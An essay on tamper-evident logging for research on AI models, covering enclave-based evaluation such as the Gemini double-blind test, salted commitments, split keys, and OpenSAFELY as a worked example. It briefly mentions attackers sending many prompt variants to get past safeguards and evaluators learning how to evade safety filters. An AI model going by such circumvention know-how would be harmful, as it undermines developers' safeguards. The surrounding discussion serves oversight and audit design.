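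Even a perfect gateway controls only the copy of the weights behind it. The host trained the model and will have other copies, which its staff can run without going through the gateway.

### Who should keep the record?

The simplest arrangement is for the host to run the gateway. Peers then have to trust the host to log every request and to give researchers no other way to reach the weights. Witnesses can't do much to check this, because they see only the tree heads the host sends them.

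If the gateway runs in an enclave, peers don't need to trust the host as much, because the attestation would reveal a replacement version that skips entries. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat this protection. Peers also have to trust the software itself, so in practice somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the hash in the attestation. Developers can make this possible with reproducible builds, which ensure that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Without them, Trask and colleagues point out, outsiders can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

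A third option is to record traffic from outside the computers. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic passing through a data centre's cables. An outside verifier receives only signed hashes of this traffic, and the data centre's owner keeps the contents. Later the verifier picks records at random, and the owner must feed the contents of those records into a sealed system that gives the verifier an answer in an agreed form.

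Taps could catch runs by the host's own staff, which an enclave would miss. But a job that stays inside one machine may send nothing over the monitored cables, so Cankaya adds other checks, such as resource accounting, which compares the recorded work with what the machines could have done. Both sides also have to guard and inspect the equipment. Cankaya doesn't rely on enclaves alone because a hostile government might have compromised their manufacturer. That worry is sensible for an arms treaty but probably excessive for a journal checking a paper.

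Random checks work better against large-scale cheating than against a few false records. If 60 records are false and the verifier checks a random 5% of all records, the chance of finding at least one false record is about

1 − 0.95^60

or 95%. But a research team may need to disguise only one bad run, and the same check has a 5% chance of finding it. For selective reporting, then, peers need a full list of runs. A small sample won't do.

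Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites criticism, and the system it describes doesn't exist yet. Enclaves are much more developed, and researchers have used them for real tests.

### The *Attestable Audits* protocol

*Attestable Audits*, from researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a protocol designed to let an auditor and a model developer who don't trust each other run a test together and give evidence of the result to the public. The protocol has three stages, each in a fresh enclave.

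The first stage is optional and prepares a large model for a small enclave. The enclave starts up, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation of its software and public key. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. The enclave then quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Finally, it hashes both versions and publishes an attestation to a transparency log, so outsiders can confirm that the smaller model came from the larger one.

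In the second stage, the developer and the auditor both check the new enclave's attestation. The developer then uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that prevents the uploaded code from interfering with the rest of the system. The test code produces a single overall result, R. The enclave publishes R with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test, then shuts down.

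The third stage is for people who use the model later. Another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, prompt, answer and audit result. This addresses the worry that a host might give researchers a tamer model than the one it sells.

The pseudocode for the second stage appears to contain a mistake. According to the text, the attestation covers the result, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation that followed it literally would let a cheater attach a real attestation to a made-up score.

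The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU):

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Less compressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
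| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The compressed model was clearly worse than the original at the exam and the summaries, and about as likely to give toxic replies. The attestation from the first stage shows where the compressed model came from, but peers still have to judge whether results from it apply to the original.

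The researchers give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. This figure seems to be for ordinary processors without an enclave, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. The enclave roughly doubled that, so by the paper's prices the full cost was about 48 times that of a GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from the ordinary processors, and the researchers think a version with suitable GPUs might cost as little as five times the normal price.

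When used as a research log, the protocol has the granularity problem described above. It publishes one aggregate result per test, so a peer who can't read the test code won't know whether R is an average over 500 prompts or the best of 500. The auditor could fix this by having the test code also produce a hash of each answer.

### A double-blind test of Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of a GPU enclave by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Computation, including file transfers, took 1 minute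 and 11 seconds of that. Before approving the run, the participants could review a shared log of all actions recorded in the project.

The 2026 evaluation used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

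1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and test code.
2. One party starts an enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to turn the enclave off.
3. Both parties ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the test to work with.
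5. Each party uploads its real files and code.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The sixth step is difficult because either party may want to hide some of its code. PySyft, the OpenMined software that managed the process, allows redactions if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, because that code can't leak the prompts.

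Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini evaluation did not fully meet this standard. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the enclave without being inspected or checked against the approved list, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted it.

Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google for part of the evidence about what its computers were running. Google owned both the model and the cloud, which weakens the argument that cheating would require two separate companies to cooperate. I don't think any of this suggests that Google cheated, but a sceptical peer would still have to rely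 on Google's word for some of the most important facts.

The public learned how the double-blind test worked but not how Gemini performed. MINT Research reports that AVERI graded its own run, gave Google a confidential report, and published no safety score. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, includes no scores or record of runs, and neither does the technical report.

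Double-blind testing also limits who can keep the log. OpenMined reports that Google couldn't see Gemini's responses to the hidden prompts, so Google couldn't have kept a full record. The evaluator or the enclave would have to keep it.

### Attesting one run does not count the others

Suppose a team runs an attested test 20 times, with small changes to the code, and publishes the run it likes best. A peer checks the signature and the hashes of the model and the test, and confirms that they belong to the published result. The attestation is correct, but it would look the same if the team had run the test only once.

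An enclave can't count the runs by itself. In *Attestable Audits*, each session starts with empty memory to prevent leaks between users, so the enclave has no record of earlier sessions. Each enclave publishes its result to a transparency log, but only at the end of the run and over a network the operator controls. The operator could block the message, leaving no public result for that run. The protocol's threat model excludes attacks that block communication, which is reasonable for a system meant to prevent forged results but allows an operator to report results selectively.

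In the Gemini procedure, the enclave runs code only after both parties approve it, so neither can secretly run an extra job there. This safeguard works if at least one party wants an honest count, but if both prefer to leave out a run, readers have no way to discover it. Each approved job may also contain a search like the script above.

The gateway described earlier would solve much of this by requiring a numbered entry before each run. A peer who saw that the published result came from run 20 could then ask about the 19 before it. The numbers have to come from one shared log, because a team could otherwise start a new log for every attempt and call each one run 1.

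### Work that happens elsewhere

Even a complete log covers only the environment that holds the weights, so it misses any work done on the same model through a public service. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had been generally available since July 2025, more than a year before Google announced the double-blind evaluation. A team could test 500 prompts on such a model through the public service, keep the 20 that worked, and run those once inside the environment. The log would show one experiment that succeeded on the first attempt.

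If the model isn't public, the team can run pilot tests on an earlier version or on an open model with similar weaknesses. Pilot tests are usually good practice, and they save scarce time in the environment. But it is misleading for the paper to present prompts that the team selected for their results as a fair sample. The host's customer records might reveal some of the earlier tests, but not those a colleague ran from a personal account or on an open model.

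Exports create a similar gap. Suppose a team exports a file of activations and analyses it in forty ways, of which one gives an interesting result. The log records the export but none of the analyses. The host could require the team to do its analysis inside the environment and export only finished tables. The log would then be more useful, but the work would be slower and the host would have more opportunity to watch it.

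Researchers can also leave with ideas without taking any files. Someone who reads a model's answers on a screen can form a hypothesis, write it into a study plan as a prediction, and return later to test it. If the environment logs when each person opened which outputs, a peer can at least compare those times with the date of the plan. The log still won't contain the researcher's notes, or a conversation in which one of the host's staff mentioned what had worked in the company's own tests.

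A journal could ask teams for a signed list of their pilots and outside analyses, and the host could add it to the log. The team then couldn't revise the list without anyone noticing after a reviewer questioned it. Peers would still have to trust the team to have listed everything.

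## Can a log be checked while its contents stay secret?

A log that recorded every prompt, output and setting would be very useful to other researchers, but publishing it would often do harm. Evaluators have the most obvious reason to object, because published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers.

Publishing the method can also spoil a test, even if the questions stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* compares this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position, and weakened the pollution controls at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the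 model during the test.

A public log would cost developers trade secrets and some security. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with deep access can learn how to get around a model's safety filters, and this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. The log would also reveal researchers' hypotheses months before their papers, along with their mistakes and working hours. The public could be at risk too, because evaluators sometimes test a version of a model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, and the transcripts may contain usable instructions for an attack.

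### Evaluators who want no log at all

Evaluators who test a model through a company's ordinary interface have to send the company their questions, so some ask it to keep nothing. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means deleting prompts and answers once the model has processed them. It still calls the questions it sends "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the test about once a year and watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private questions.

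In June 2026 this policy conflicted with a new rule at Anthropic, which began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Peers want records for much the same reason. If a team tries hundreds of prompts and reports only the best one, you can't tell from any single request.

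ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under the new rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. In September, Anthropic had offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 as an interim measure, which may have settled the dispute.

Zero retention protects the evaluator's questions but makes auditing harder. If the host deletes everything, only the evaluator has a record, so a peer who suspects selective reporting has to rely on the evaluator's own files. The evaluator also can't easily confirm that the host deleted anything. Zero retention may not cover all data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises customers to ask whether it includes metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. An evaluator who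 wants a tamper-evident log would need the agreement to say that the host may keep hashes.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for ways to keep records that their staff can't read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns of misuse across requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that keeps logs in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer.

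Either design could let an evaluator hide its questions from the host while the host still monitored for misuse. Neither would help peers, because the evaluator could still delete an awkward transcript from its own storage. For peers to notice a deletion, the evaluator has to publish something about each transcript when it is created, without revealing its contents.

### Sealing one entry

Publishing a plain hash of a log entry isn't enough to keep the entry secret. Suppose an entry reads "deception rate: 37%" and the host publishes only its hash. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so anyone who knows the format can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches.

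Short prompts are harder to guess but still not safe. A rival with a list of ten million likely test questions and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can check the whole list in ten seconds. Inclusion proofs can make this worse by revealing the hashes of other entries. In the eight-entry log described earlier, the host proves that entry 3 is in the log by handing over three hashes, including entry 4's. If entry 4 is short, the peer may be able to guess it.

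The solution is to add a salt, a long random string, to the entry before hashing it:

```
salt3 = 256 random bits
c3    = H("deception rate: 37%", salt3)
```

The log then holds c3 in place of the entry. This is a commitment, a published value that fixes some content without revealing it. A rival who suspects that the answer is 37% can't test the guess without the salt, and there are about 10^77 possible salts. The team can't later claim that c3 stood for 12% either, because it would have to find another salt that gave the same hash, which isn't feasible.

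To open entry 3, the team gives a peer the text, the salt and an inclusion proof. The peer hashes the text with the salt, checks that the result is c3, and uses the proof to confirm that c3 is in the log that witnesses signed. The other entries stay sealed, and guessing them from the hashes in the proof no longer works. Each entry needs its own salt. If the team used one salt for the whole log, opening entry 3 would reveal that salt, and peers could go back to guessing the other entries.

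A team could also salt each field of an entry separately. It could then show a reviewer a run's score and reason for stopping without revealing the prompt.

Even when entries are sealed, outsiders can count them and see when they appeared, so a rival might infer from a burst of activity that a new model is nearly ready. Nobody can recover a transcript from its commitment, so someone has to keep the original and the salt.

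### Who gets to open the log

Hosts and researchers could give peers access to a log in at least four ways. In all of them, peers also have to trust whoever recorded the entries.

| Arrangement | What a peer learns | Whom the peer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everything in the log | Nobody else |
| Publication after a delay | The number of entries at first, and the contents later | Whoever holds the contents, to release them on time |
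| Sealed entries opened to a journal or auditor | The number of entries, and what the auditor reports about them | The auditor, to read carefully and report honestly |
| Keys split among several holders | The number of entries, and whatever enough holders agree to open | Enough of the holders, to cooperate when they should and not before |

Immediate publication suits a study that uses public questions and produces harmless answers. A delay works for information that stops being sensitive, such as a researcher's ideas or the questions in a retired test. OpenSAFELY releases researchers' code after a delay. But instructions for making a weapon will be just as dangerous in five years, so those entries should go only to an auditor. Peers then have to trust the auditor's account of the entries, though a second auditor could open the same commitments and check the first one's report.

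*Ensuring mutual privacy* acknowledges a compelling objection, that evaluators' work should be public so that others can judge its quality, but suggests accrediting evaluators instead, or matching the openness of each evaluation to its sensitivity. The openness of research logs could also depend on their sensitivity, and a single study might use more than one of the four arrangements.

Splitting the decryption key avoids dependence on one auditor. The team encrypts the log's contents and divides the key into n shares, so that any k holders can rebuild the key but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The holders might be the host, the evaluator, a journal, a government safety institute and a university, with any three of the five able to open the log. It would then take three holders to open the log improperly or, by refusing, to keep it closed.

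The number of shares needed to open the log, k, greatly affects the risk that it can never be opened. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of losing its share over ten years. If opening the log requires all five shares, there is a 41% chance that nobody will be able to open it after ten years. If any three are enough, the chance is under 1%.

The holders also need to know that the encrypted contents match the public commitments, since otherwise the file they hold might be meaningless. If the gateway described earlier creates both at the same time, the team cannot substitute anything. Without a gateway, the holders could open a few entries early on to check for a match.

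### A design for secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem in the US courts. Police and other agencies can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. In 2016 Google received 27,850 data requests from US law enforcement. Judges often seal the orders so that suspects don't find out, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts tend to forget about the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order. The researchers wanted to give the public more assurance than a cover sheet could, while revealing less.

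In their design, a judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public append-only ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company, and the company posts a commitment to the data it hands over. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and can check the text against the commitment.

The agency and the company must also show that they followed the order while it is still secret. They do this with zero-knowledge arguments, which convince a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, an agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one in the judge's order without revealing the address. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the address matches the one in one of up to 1,000 recent orders.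 It can also prove that it can open its own commitment.

In tests, each argument took up to a couple of minutes to create and at most about a third of a second to check. The setup uses random numbers that somebody has to destroy afterwards, because anyone who kept them might be able to prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore want several institutions to do the setup jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

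The design also produces national statistics without collecting each court's figures in one place. Every judge splits a number into twelve random shares and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts. If there were only three appeals courts, a judge who had issued 14 orders might send them 903, −411 and −478, which add up to 14. In a simplified version of the scheme, each appeals court adds up the shares it gets from all the judges, and the appeals courts' subtotals add up to the national total. As long as at least one appeals court keeps its shares secret, nobody can work out an individual judge's number.

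The twelve courts' part of this calculation took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Harder questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes to answer in the larger tests. These were simulations on one computer with made-up numbers. The team was still exploring a prototype with federal judges in 2018, according to MIT News.

### Counting runs without reading them

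A research log can publish the number of runs in a study using only the simplest of these tools. Each entry could show a study number, a run number and a time, with everything else sealed. If a paper on study 17 reports forty runs and the log shows sixty, a peer can ask about the other twenty without reading any prompts.

The team could also use zero-knowledge arguments to prove, for example, that all sixty runs used the same model, without revealing which version it was.

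Counting is harder if the study number must also be secret, perhaps because the host doesn't want rivals to see how heavily it is testing a new model. The team could prove that the forty published runs belong to one study, using the kind of argument that matches two commitments. To show that the study had no other runs, it would also have to prove that every other entry in the log belongs to a different study. Frankle and colleagues say their method could handle comparisons other than equality, but they didn't build this one. The proof would also take far more computation, because it has to cover every entry in the log, while their arguments never open more than two commitments. Making the study number public would usually be easier.

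Hosts at several companies could use joint statistics to work out how many of last year's studies left more than ten runs unreported, without any host disclosing its own figure. The method guarantees that the hosts' figures are added correctly, but it doesn't check whether they are true. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will supply true figures, but a peer may not want to assume this of a host whose reputation depends on the result.

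AI research differs from the courts in other ways too. Agencies and companies can report each other to a judge, who has no stake in hiding an order. Frankle and colleagues concede that an agency and a company could collude and post nothing, and that a judge may discover this only if the data is later used as evidence in a trial. In AI research, the host and the visiting team could also collude, and there may never be a trial to expose them. A journal that required logged results could take the judge's role, but it would see only the papers the team chose to submit.

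Court orders also have fairly clear rules, which software can check by, for example, testing whether two email addresses match. It can't check whether a research team had a good reason to throw out a run. Frankle and colleagues suggest clinical trials as another use for their design. Trials are closer to AI research, since companies have commercial secrets and an interest in the outcome, but the paper only sketches how the design would work there.

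### False entries, lost keys and cautious researchers

A sealed log entry can still be false, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. Commitments make lying harder because the team has to commit to an account before it knows which entries an auditor will pick or what a reviewer will ask. The team has much less opportunity to invent entries if the gateway writes them.

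A team with an embarrassing run might also claim to have lost the salt. A zero-knowledge argument posted with the commitment would prove that the team could open the entry when it was posted, but the team could still lose the salt later. Journals could discourage this by treating any entry that nobody can open as an unfavourable result. Under that rule, a hostile host could damage a study by losing keys on purpose, so the researchers should keep their own copies.

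An auditor or key holder can also fail. An auditor who depends on the host for future work may report that all is well even when the entries show otherwise. A key holder may refuse to open an entry, or forget to, as the courts did. If every entry has a public expiry date, anyone can see which ones are overdue. Splitting the key among independent holders prevents one refusal from keeping an entry sealed. If the host funds three of five holders, it may in effect control the log.

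Holders could also open entries in secret, since reading a sealed file doesn't change its commitment. Anthropic says that a tamper-proof log records every time its staff look at retained customer data, and that the reviewers can't suppress the record. An escrow could adopt the same rule and add outside witnesses, so that peers wouldn't have to take the company's word. It could also use a separate key for each study, so that opening one study wouldn't expose the others.

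Logging may also deter critical research, a problem cryptography can only partly solve. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that hosts grant access voluntarily and can refuse it if they dislike an evaluator's terms, so evaluators have little bargaining power. A researcher who expects the host to read every query may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the host. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often researchers hold back.

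Hosts have some good reasons to watch evaluators. Evaluators often need permission to do things that ordinary users can't, and the host wants to know that they stay within the agreed limits. After an early audit by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. *Ensuring mutual privacy* argues, however, that a host can offer much of this help without watching, by giving evaluators better access and more information.

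A sealed log would let the host see that runs were taking place, and perhaps receive narrow alerts about misuse, without reading the researcher's questions. It could also protect a researcher who criticizes the host. If the host accused the researcher of breaking the rules, the researcher could show an auditor the relevant entries instead of relying on memory.

Peers can still count the runs in a sealed log, and researchers who know that every abandoned attempt will be visible may try fewer odd ideas. Teams could label runs as exploratory so that peers didn't mistake dead ends for hidden failures. They would have to apply the label before each run started. Otherwise, they could use it afterwards to excuse any result they didn't like.

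## What does a public log of every analysis show in practice?

OpenSAFELY, the platform for research on English patient records, publishes a log of every analysis that researchers run on it. It has much the same problem as an environment that holds model weights, since outsiders can't repeat the work.

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY for NHS England in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply record systems to general practices, and covers more than 99% of people in England (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, *OpenSAFELY*, 2024). In February 2026 it began taking applications for research on subjects other than COVID-19 (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today*, 2026).

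Researchers can run code on the real records only through the platform, so every analysis is logged. This is the "no entry, no run" rule described earlier, applied nationally. TPP and EMIS still hold the original records, and the log can't show what they do with them outside the platform. Similarly, a log of research on an AI model couldn't show what the company does with spare copies of the weights.

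### From dummy data to a released table

To study a drug's side effects, for example, a researcher first writes a query that selects the patients and the facts about them that the study needs. OpenSAFELY then generates dummy data, which are random records with the same structure as the real ones. The researcher uses these to write and test the analysis code on their own computer.

Next, the researcher puts the code on GitHub, a website that stores programs along with each saved version, called a commit. The code is split into steps, such as extracting patients' data or fitting a statistical model. A short file lists the steps, their order, and the expected outputs and required software version for each. The researcher asks to run some or all of the steps through a public website, OpenSAFELY Jobs, which records who made the request and when. The platform then runs the code inside the data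 centre.

Researchers can never open the most sensitive outputs, such as the patient-by-patient dataset, and can only run more code on them. They can view tables and graphs in a secure system called Airlock. If they want to take a table out, at least two trained people check by hand that nobody could identify a patient from it. The Bennett Institute says the platform keeps a full audit record of this checking, and that many outputs never leave.

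Under OpenSAFELY's *Publication of Results Policy*, the Bennett Institute and the government's Department of Health and Social Care currently conduct a separate review of every paper before publication, when its results and conclusion are final. An AI company that reads a visiting team's report before release has a similar role. But if an OpenSAFELY paper never appeared, the public could still see that the team had run the analyses.

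### Tracing one paper

In *The safety of antivirals and neutralising monoclonal antibodies used in prehospital treatment*, Bechman, Green and colleagues (2024) compared 37,449 people who took one of three COVID-19 drugs with 109,647 who were eligible but untreated. Patients given sotrovimab, one of the three drugs, had drug reactions at about three times the rate of untreated patients. These reactions were rare, however, and the researchers concluded that all three drugs were acceptably safe.

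The paper's code is in a GitHub repository whose name leads to the right project on the jobs website. Finding the paper from the project is harder, because the page for OpenSAFELY's *Effectiveness safety sotrovimab molnupiravir* project describes a comparison of how well two of the drugs work and links to a different paper under "main results". The safety study has its own workspace (roughly a folder for one line of analysis) within the project.

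OpenSAFELY's *Logs* lists seven early requests in the workspace, from 13 June to 6 July 2023, all of which failed. In one of them, OpenSAFELY's *Job request* 18373, the platform extracted both groups of patients, but the step that prepared the variables stopped with an error. Four later steps, including the main statistical model, never started. A peer can therefore tell from the page that this request produced no comparison of the drugs for anyone to hide, but not what the error was.

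Request 19611 went better. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for it shows that all nine steps succeeded, over almost 69 hours. The main model produced graphs for eight outcomes, including drug reactions, hospital admission and death. The team later reran six of the steps with new code. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for request 19802 shows that the same model then produced graphs for 21 outcomes. The 13 added outcomes were individual side effects or small groups of them, such as rash and diarrhoea.

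Each page identifies the version of the code and lets a peer compare it with other versions to find the lines that changed. Neither page explains why they changed. The team may have planned all along to break the results down, or may have thought of it after seeing the first set. Nothing in the log suggests misconduct, and the paper does report on individual side effects. But a peer would have to ask the team whether the first results had prompted the second analysis.

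OpenSAFELY lists another 17 requests in this workspace from 27 September to 14 December, of which 10 succeeded and 7 failed. These labels show only whether the software ran without crashing, so a run that finds no difference between the drugs still counts as a success. A misspelled file name can be enough to cause a failure. The successes matter more for selective reporting, because they gave the team results that it could have left out of the paper.

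A peer can see from the code that a step was meant to produce a certain table, but the log doesn't contain the table's numbers, so the peer can't read them unless the team had the table released.

Other projects are harder to follow. The OpenSAFELY project *Coverage, effectiveness and safety of neutralising monoclonal antibodies or antivirals* lists two papers, a report and 14 workspaces. One of the papers, *Trends, variation, and clinical characteristics of recipients of antiviral drugs* (Green, Curtis and colleagues, 2023), measured how many eligible patients received treatment. It names one code repository, but ten of the workspaces use it, with labels such as "outcomes", "draft-report" and "helen-edits2". Anyone counting the runs behind the paper would first have to decide which of the ten to include.

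A request can also be very large. Of the 25 requests in a September 2025 snapshot of OpenSAFELY's platform-wide *Event log*, 13 had succeeded, 11 had failed and one was still running. One of the failed requests had 904 steps, only one of which had finished. The site lists the steps separately, which helps, but any step could still hide a search like the script shown earlier.

### When the code becomes public

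OpenSAFELY lets researchers keep their code private while they work, but they must publish it when they share the results, or within 12 months of first running code on the real data if the project is still going. Until then, under OpenSAFELY's *GitHub Organisation User Access Policy*, only members of the platform's GitHub organisation can read it. Nab and colleagues describe a public log of every line of code ever run on the real data, but for up to a year an outsider may be able to see only that a run took place.

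The 12-month limit matters most for studies that never produce a paper. If teams had to release their code only when they published, a team that disliked its results could keep its code private forever by not writing them up.

OpenSAFELY requires researchers to share their code, and the rule seems to work. Nab and colleagues checked all 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers listed in PubMed on 8 January 2024, which came from 11 organisations, and found that code had been shared for every one. They cite a meta-analysis that found a rate below 0.5% in medical research generally since 2016. However, the difference mostly measures compliance with the rule and doesn't show whether researchers reported all their analyses.

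Shared code also has to run. Nab and colleagues cite a study of code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, in which 74% of R files failed when rerun, and 56% still failed after the researchers fixed common problems. OpenSAFELY reduces this risk by keeping old versions of its software available, and anyone can run a study's code on dummy data. A dummy run confirms that the code works, but confirming the published numbers would require running it on the real records.

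### Does the log discourage data dredging?

Nab and colleagues claim that the public log discourages data dredging, which means testing one hypothesis after another on a dataset until one yields a finding. The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024) repeats the claim. No published study seems to have tested it. Nab and colleagues propose research on whether the platform increases code review and saves researchers time, but not on whether it reduces data dredging.

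The claim is plausible. Researchers who know that their names and run times will be public may be less inclined to keep testing hypotheses until one gives a positive result. The dummy data probably helps more. It doesn't reproduce the relationships in the real records, so researchers can't use it to find out which hypothesis those records support. They have to make a logged request, and the answer can take days. One failed run in OpenSAFELY's records lasted 205 hours.

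However, the traced study shows how easily a team can add thirteen outcomes after a first successful run. This may have been entirely proper, but the log did not prevent it, and a team with worse motives could have done the same. The log's deterrent effect also depends on researchers expecting someone to check it. A proper test might compare OpenSAFELY papers with similar papers from platforms that have no public log, and count how many of the outcomes in each team's code were published. That count would be difficult because the other platforms rarely publish the code.

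### Trusting the operator

OpenSAFELY's log doesn't appear to be cryptographically tamper-evident. The public pages show no signed tree heads, hash chain or inclusion proofs. A job page gives times recorded by the data centre's computers, some identifiers and the first seven characters of a commit's hash.

The commit hash protects the code. Git, which GitHub is built on, keeps commits in a hash chain, so anyone with a copy of a repository can detect a rewritten history. Seven characters of a hash are weak evidence by themselves, because they allow only 16^7, or about 268 million, combinations. A computer trying a million versions a second could produce a different commit with the same seven characters in about five minutes. A peer who wants lasting evidence should save the full hash.

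Nothing similar protects the list of runs. If the operator deleted request 19802, no hash in the repository would change. The missing number might reveal the deletion, since request numbers seem to run in order across the platform, but a number can also be missing for harmless reasons. OpenSAFELY's *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added*, a notice from September 2023, describes the platform-wide log as a complete record of all requests ever run, but outsiders can't verify that.

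There is no sign that anyone has altered the log. Doing so might be risky, because the data centres, GitHub and the researchers may all have records that would contradict a false version. But none of them countersigns the log as a witness would. The Bennett Institute, which operates the platform, also uses it, and 12 of the 25 requests in the September 2025 snapshot belonged to its projects. An AI developer that logged its own staff's research would also be both operator and user, with more money at stake.

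The platform could add protection fairly easily by putting its existing entries in a Merkle tree and sending the tree heads to outside witnesses. Researchers wouldn't have to change how they work.

### The log files that stay private

Whenever a job runs, OpenSAFELY saves a second kind of log, which contains whatever text the code prints, such as error messages. If a researcher's code prints the first ten rows of a table, the log will contain details of real patients, though without their names.

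OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids researchers to run such commands on real data. In case someone does so by accident, the platform shows researchers only the last 10 kilobytes of each log file, typically a few hundred lines. It stores the full file securely, and its support staff can give access in exceptional cases. OpenSAFELY almost never releases log files to the public because they are hard to check.

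The result is a public list of jobs whose contents are private, much like the sealed logs in the previous section. But OpenSAFELY doesn't publish a commitment to each log file, so an investigator who obtained a file years later couldn't use the public record to confirm that it was the original.

### What carries over to model weights

AI models are easier to audit than patient records in one respect, because a saved model's weights don't change. TPP's database changes every week as patients move between practices and doctors correct old entries, so nobody can exactly repeat an analysis after the next rebuild. Nab and colleagues describe a project that tried to reproduce 150 studies of health records and came close in most cases. In one study, however, the data had changed between versions, and the reproduction included a larger, older and sicker group of patients. With an AI model, if the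 host keeps the file, a peer who gains access ten years later can check its hash and test exactly the same model, although the answers may still vary with random seeds and hardware.

The use of dummy data is harder to carry over to AI models. The obvious equivalent is a stand-in model, such as a small open one, on which a team could develop its scripts before sending them to the real model. But the team could also use it for the unlogged pilot tests described earlier, because a prompt that makes one language model lie will often work on another. A program that returned random text would avoid this problem and be enough to test whether a script runs, but it would be useless for designing prompts.

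Submitting analyses as jobs without seeing the data also suits some AI research better than others. A benchmark with fixed questions would fit OpenSAFELY's system well. But a researcher probing a model for dangerous behaviour usually has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next, so submitting every question as a separate job would be very slow. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that even with medical records, working without seeing the data can make problems harder to solve, and that dummy data can't show whether a study is feasible.

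The rule on publishing code works only if the code is harmless to publish. OpenSAFELY researchers write their code without seeing patient data, so it contains none. UK Biobank, a large British health database, has to be more careful because researchers may have run their scripts on the real data. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to check new commits with a special tool before posting code on GitHub. AI evaluators' code often includes the secret test questions, and 12 months may be too soon to publish a test that is still in use.

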